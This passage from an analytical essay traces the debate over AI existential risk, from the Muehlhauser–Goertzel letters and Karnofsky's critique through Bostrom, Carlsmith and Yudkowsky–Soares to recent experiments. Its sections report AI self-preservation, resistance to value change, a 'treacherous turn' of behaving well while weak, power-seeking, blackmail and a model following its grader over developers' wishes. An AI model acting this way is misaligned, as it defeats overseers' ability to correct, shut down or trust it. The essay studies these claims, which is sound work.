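Ten days after Muehlhauser's farewell letter, Holden Karnofsky made the same complaint about the institute. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities and might have directed donors to the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. Karnofsky had objections to the institute's argument, but did not think they amounted to a tight rebuttal, because the institute's case was "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible".

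Karnofsky's first objection was that the fragility of values undermined the institute's own remedy. Even if the institute designed an AGI with a supposedly Friendly goal, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the formal argument that it was safe, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. The programmers might have formalized the wrong idea of safety, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world that showed up only after it had begun to change things. If small errors are as deadly as the institute believed, a proof of safety gives much less protection than the Scary Idea implies.

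His other main objection was to the assumption that an AGI would be an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way, as a "tool", and that the institute had simply assumed a machine driven by a central goal. He noted that the Muehlhauser and Salamon paper made this assumption too. Goertzel had questioned the same assumption three weeks earlier, for quite different reasons, when he doubted that a superhuman mind would be optimizing anything.

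Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's draft before publication. He commented that the complaints were generally either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the point about tools in the second group. In a longer answer that summer, Yudkowsky argued that a system that only gives advice still needs some standard for choosing what to tell people, and that standard can be wrong. It might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no human could verify it. Muehlhauser added that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

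These are good reasons to think that tools wouldn't be perfectly safe and that people would also build other things. They don't show that advanced AI built without a proof of safety will very probably kill everyone. Karnofsky had anticipated that people would build other things, and thought this called for security measures against reckless programmers more than for a theory of Friendliness. In his full reply, Muehlhauser defended a more modest case that didn't require a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds, so people should do that research now. He had condensed this argument from the outline of a paper that he and three colleagues hadn't had the resources to write.

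The institute kept publishing on parts of the problem. In 2013, after it had become MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote a long report on whether a machine's gains from improving itself would keep growing. In *New report*, he hoped that economists would take up the open problems he had listed. Three years later he gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of statements about unfriendly AI and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but could not tell whether he agreed with the rest of the first statement because it had too much jargon. By then Yudkowsky had divided the argument into premises, but he had not yet put them in a form that an interested outsider could accept or reject.

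### Bostrom and Carlsmith

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for more of the steps than anyone at the institute had. He discussed how fast a takeoff might be and how the leading project could gain a decisive advantage. He combined this with two ideas Goertzel had already rejected in the letters: that almost any goal can go with high intelligence, and that many goals lead a machine to seek resources. He also described a "treacherous turn". An unfriendly machine has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off, so good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good behaviour later. This argument is the most serious challenge to Goertzel's plan of learning AGI ethics from early systems.

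Bostrom gave no probability, and presented catastrophe as a plausible default outcome rather than a near-certainty. Hanson objected that Bostrom had written at length about the consequences of a very fast takeoff but gave little argument for expecting one. Hanson thinks innovation usually comes in many small pieces spread across the economy, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. If he is right, the leading project is much less likely to gain a decisive advantage, although the treacherous turn remains a problem for anyone testing a machine.

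Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) came much closer to what Goertzel had asked for. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the case into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
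| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause very great damage | 65% |
| This will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The original figure includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, whereas the Scary Idea is about what happens if people do. Assuming the first two rows are true gives about 10 per cent. Assuming the third as well, that safe systems are much harder to build, gives about 25 per cent. The most explicit version of the argument therefore produced a risk that ought to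 worry anyone, but it did not come near "highly likely", let alone "almost certain".

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed the report and put the risk far higher. He objected that dividing an outcome into many stages tends to push the estimate down, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. That is a real danger, but Carlsmith's layout also lets a critic name the row they would change and the number they would put there. Goertzel could not do that with the institute's argument in 2012.

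### "No standard argument"

Yudkowsky and Soares came closest to the original Scary Idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main premise is that developers can't predict which preferences their training methods will give a mature AI, and that those preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones. They also argue that people get only one try, since any safety method must work the first time an AI becomes strong enough to win. In an online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty, but they still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

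Two months after the book came out, three founders of Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, made almost the same complaint as Goertzel. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that their critics told them their work would destroy the world, but that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They chose the book as the nearest thing to one, but found that it offered parables instead of the premises and evidence they wanted.

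The book's online appendix lists cases of AI misbehaviour, such as a model that blackmailed someone and a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that such behaviour was rare and recognisably human, and so poor evidence for alien drives. They also rejected the idea that people would get only one try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expected AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people could find and correct problems.

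A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. answered them paragraph by paragraph. S.K. condensed the book's argument, chapter by chapter, into a few sentences to show that a reader could extract it from the metaphors. S.K. cited the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o had developed as an example of an alien drive, and added that human-like drives wouldn't be reassuring either, since humans have committed genocide. S.K. also argued that the good behaviour of current models proves little, because no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so none would gain anything by trying.

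That last reply weakens the case for confidence on both sides. If a safe model and a dangerous one would behave alike until they were strong enough to win, years of helpful chatbots neither refute nor support Yudkowsky and Soares. A theory may be true before anyone can test it, but it is hard to see how anyone could be overwhelmingly confident in it. The middle stage that Barnett and colleagues described could provide evidence, because an AI strong enough to resist control in some situations would have something to gain from trying, and people could watch what it did.

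If Barnett and colleagues meant that nobody had written the argument down, they were wrong, because Bostrom and Carlsmith had both done so at length. But the detailed premises and the extreme confidence still come from different writers. Carlsmith assigned a probability to every step and arrived at a much lower risk than the Scary Idea claims, while Yudkowsky and Soares defend something very like the Scary Idea without a comparable chain of estimates.

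### Muehlhauser and MIRI after 2012

MIRI spent the next few years mostly on mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser told Karnofsky about pilot projects, grant applications and finding people to attend technical workshops. One workshop had led to work by researcher Paul Christiano on how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps on Facebook.

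Muehlhauser left in 2015 to work for GiveWell, his critic's organisation, and stayed with the part of it that became Open Philanthropy. He wrote a long report on which beings are conscious, and later led the organisation's grant-making on AI governance and policy. In April 2023 he published twelve "tentative" ideas for American AI policy, including licences for developing the most advanced models, tracking of advanced chips, safety testing and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. He no longer made proof of safety a condition for developing advanced AI.

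At the end of 2020, MIRI acknowledged that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would come ahead of technical research, and that spring it said explicitly that its main aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Muehlhauser had never called for a halt in the letters.

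MIRI now describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments intervene to stop the work, and its research leadership puts the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response. In one respect this claim is bolder than the Scary Idea, because MIRI's figure also has to account for the chance that nobody builds such a machine.

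## Whether intelligence and training shape a machine's goals

Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of disaster mainly because they think training will almost never give an AI the preferences people want. Goertzel is hopeful because he thinks an intelligent machine that grows up among people will tend to have good preferences. Muehlhauser and Goertzel began arguing about this in their first letters, where they discussed a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

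### The Mickey Mouse machine

Goertzel raised the example himself on 13 January 2012. He defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", so by his definition a machine that achieved the example's goal would be very intelligent. He found the definition useful in his work but thought it missed something, because the goal seemed stupid to him and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He hoped for a future account of intelligence in which some goals really would be more stupid than others.

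Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by the standard of other goals, such as Goertzel's. If a machine's final goal is to fill the universe with Mickey Mouse shapes, then making more of them is the intelligent thing for it to do. He then asked, without using the word "stupid," whether a vastly superhuman machine with this goal would decide to change it. He thought not, for reasons Omohundro had given in a 2008 paper. A machine that gave up the goal would make fewer of the shapes, so the change would be a bad idea by the standard of its present goal.

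Goertzel answered on 10 March that such a machine might be impossible to build. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so he expected any real intelligence to run partly on processes that it isn't aware of and that interact with the world around it. Its goals could then drift without the machine deciding to change them. This is a good answer, because Muehlhauser had asked only about deliberate changes. But it isn't obvious where the drift would lead. A machine that lost interest in Mickey Mouse might adopt another goal just as arbitrary, and the same process could wear away a friendly goal.

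Goertzel therefore needed a reason to expect drift toward *better* goals, and the one he gave is circular. He suggested that real superintelligences might be unable to adopt some goals "due to their stupidity", but the test he suggested for a stupid goal was whether an intelligent system, free to interact with the universe and revise its goals, would be very unlikely to end up with it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but pointed out that the institute, which paid people to work on such questions, had none for its side either. Muehlhauser dropped the example the next day.

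Muehlhauser assumed that a rational machine would protect its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require this, because a machine that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. A LessWrong commenter objected that this was a debate over words. The commenter was afraid of machines that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him a murderer. I think the commenter is right about the Mickey Mouse machine. If it cares about how many of the shapes there will be, it has a reason to prevent a change to its goal beforehand, whether or not rationality requires it to.

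Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion in Muehlhauser's favour in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose desires are unknown, and so treats the value she places on each outcome as random. In one example, Sia can keep her desires and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If the three values are independent and come from the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them, which is a real tendency but far from a guarantee.

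### What is possible and what is likely

In April, Muehlhauser recommended Bostrom's recent paper "The Superintelligent Will", and Goertzel objected to both of its main theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel answered that nobody should care what is possible in principle. He instead proposed an interdependency thesis, which holds that in the actual world, levels of intelligence will be "highly correlated" with particular distributions of final goals.

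The two theses are compatible. Suppose a thousand companies each built a superintelligence, and one of them was a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi. That machine would show that a superintelligence can have such a goal, but the other 999 could still show a strong correlation between intelligence and goals. In his 2015 review, Goertzel compared the orthogonality thesis to the fact that classical thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, a possibility nobody worries about. In the 2026 debate with Shapira, he called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", although he also said it was probably true.

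But Bostrom had made a practical claim as well. He wrote that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel said, fairly, that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. His own reply was no better supported: he thought that calculating pi was too simple a goal to need a superintelligence, so a machine with this goal would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. A reader pointed out that people happily spend their lives on pi, proving theorems about it, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers to calculate it. A simple goal can evidently keep a good mind busy, though those people also want other things. (Muehlhauser's own example, a machine set on settling the Riemann hypothesis by any means, is still untested. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but doing a task is different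 from having it as a final goal.)

The orthogonality thesis is more useful than the chicken example suggests, because it blocks the tempting inference that an extremely intelligent machine will want good things. Tarsney (2025) uses it this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Training a system to be very good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. Goertzel can't provide that guarantee either, since he has no argument that a nasty AGI would become kind.

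The interdependency thesis is also less reassuring than Goertzel seems to have thought, because it doesn't specify which goals go with high intelligence. If the usual ways of making machines more intelligent also made them more likely to seek power, the thesis would be true and the Singularity Institute would still have been right to worry.

The same gap appears in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which takes Goertzel's side. It calls scenarios like the paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal, "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values completely. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems true of animals, but those values are the organism's own and need not protect others, such as the mice a cat hunts.

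### From useful means to likely behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, builds on Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to do certain things. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four of them: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nobody has to program these in. For example, a machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to make Mickey Mouse shapes both have reason to avoid shutdown, because neither can make further progress once it is switched off.

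Goertzel thought that the argument depended on evolution. If many separate AIs competed for resources, those that protected themselves would survive, and the drives would spread. He doubted this would happen and expected something more like a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than human minds but not completely merged. Muehlhauser agreed that a population of competing AIs was unlikely, but said he had never thought the argument needed one. He was right that it doesn't need one, because the malaria machine has a reason to stay switched on even if it is the only AI in the world.

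Goertzel had a much better objection to Bostrom's wording. Bostrom wrote that some means would improve a machine's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion followed, because a "wide range" of goals might include few of the goals that real machines will have. In 2015 he asked whether the range covered 90 per cent of those goals, 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and said nobody knew enough to give even a rough number.

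Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems make plans to achieve their final goals rather than simply following fixed rules for each situation. If resources would help, they will plan to get them. If the makers add a rule against this, he argued, a superhuman machine will realise that it could do better without the rule and try to invent a way around it.

This explains why a machine would consider taking resources, but not why it would decide that taking them was worthwhile. It also assumes that the rule is separate from the machine's goals. Someone who avoids stealing because they care about the victims, for example, isn't looking for a way around the law.

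More than a decade later, two philosophers rejected the same inference. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly says that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that an argument for extinction has to show that machines would permanently disempower humanity to get power, not just that they would seek some power, as most people do.

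### What follows from random goals

Gallow also asked what a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would tend to do if its desires were random. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose among four others tomorrow. If she knows what the others are, she takes today's prize only when she prefers it to all four, so she waits four times in five. In this sense, random desires make her more likely to keep her options open. Gallow found two other tendencies, toward keeping one's desires and toward acts that leave less to chance. He found none toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

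Gallow argues that Sia would not necessarily remove people to keep her options open, because other agents tend to create decisions and a world without humans might offer her fewer choices. His results assume that she chooses rationally. They also assume that she has desires and could want anything at all, two assumptions he doubts but grants for the sake of argument.

Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to Bostrom. He also assumes random goals and a machine that always maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He measures power by the range of probabilities a machine can bring about. A machine with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a machine that survives can usually get the same results as a dead one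 by doing nothing.

But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what a machine will choose in such cases. His proof uses two positions that give a machine different kinds of power over four possible outcomes. In the first, the machine can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the chance that a machine gets an outcome it likes.

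| Machine | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes all but one) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 33% | 50% |

The easily pleased machine will choose the position that protects it from the one bad outcome, while the other will choose the position that gives it a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can predict a machine's choice without knowing which kind it is.

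The problem largely disappears when a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that nearly every goal then favours taking it, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. In a world of many rivals, like the present one, convergence may have very little predictive value. So the strength of Bostrom's argument depends on how far ahead one system could get. Goertzel expects a short gap between human-level AGI and superintelligence, which makes near-absolute power easier to imagine. He relies on the AIs sharing knowledge and cooperating, because he thinks cooperation solves more hard problems than competition.

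Thorstad doubts that counting possible goals can establish much. He examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that if you shuffle the rewards among the possible states of a simple world, most arrangements favour staying switched on, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the machine can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make machines safe, or a sensible machine would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

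He also argues that counting ignores how a machine got its goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. This argument is close to Goertzel's complaint about random minds, and it also applies to Gallow's and Tarsney's calculations if anyone uses them as forecasts. Those calculations describe what to expect when we know nothing about a machine's goals. How much they matter in practice depends on how well training can control those goals.

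### Teaching a machine good values

In 2025 Goertzel wrote that large language models had already shown that "intelligence and values aren't orthogonal". He argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans are compassionate more broadly than most other mammals. He also took people's ability to influence language models through training as a hint that machines can learn values. The comparison with animals is selective, since octopuses are also intelligent but mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another. And if people can change a model's values while leaving its abilities mostly intact, that is evidence for orthogonality.

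Betley and colleagues (2025) came close to showing that in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure computer code without warning the user. Then they asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect almost disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

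That comparison favours Goertzel's claim that values are interwoven with the rest of what a model knows. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions and applied it far beyond programming. But the experiment also favours the institute on a point that matters more for safety, because it shows that a model can acquire broadly bad values from a narrow lesson that never mentions them.

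Follow-up work gave both sides further evidence. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), reported that models trained on bad medical advice and other harmful data gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment. This supports Goertzel's belief that people can teach values, but values that change so easily are hard to trust. It also does not settle the Mickey Mouse question, because the researchers changed the models from outside and the models had no opportunity to protect their goals.

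Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for values that nobody had deliberately trained into language models. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. Larger models were more consistent, and their preferences were more like one another's. Goertzel predicted this sort of correlation, but the models might agree simply because they learned from much the same internet text.

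The content of the preferences was less reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having people change their values. The consistency of the preferences favours Muehlhauser's picture of advanced machines as optimizers, which Goertzel doubted. But the models were answering forced-choice questions, and they might act quite differently.

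Thorstad is more optimistic about language models. The standard examples of training gone wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its makers wanted it to open chests. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that capable systems will be much less prone to such mistakes. But as Sotala pointed out in 2012, a machine can understand what people want without caring about it.

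*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two more clearly. It studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

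Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had told the models what the people wanted. The result supports the institute's fear that training can instil a goal nobody intended, and it counts against the view that better understanding brings better values by itself. It also fits the interdependency thesis, since the same training that makes a model more capable pushed it toward a particular kind of goal. But it doesn't establish that pleasing the grader was o3's final goal, or that a model with safety training would behave the same way. It also doesn't test Goertzel's proposal to build compassion into a different kind of machine and raise it among people.
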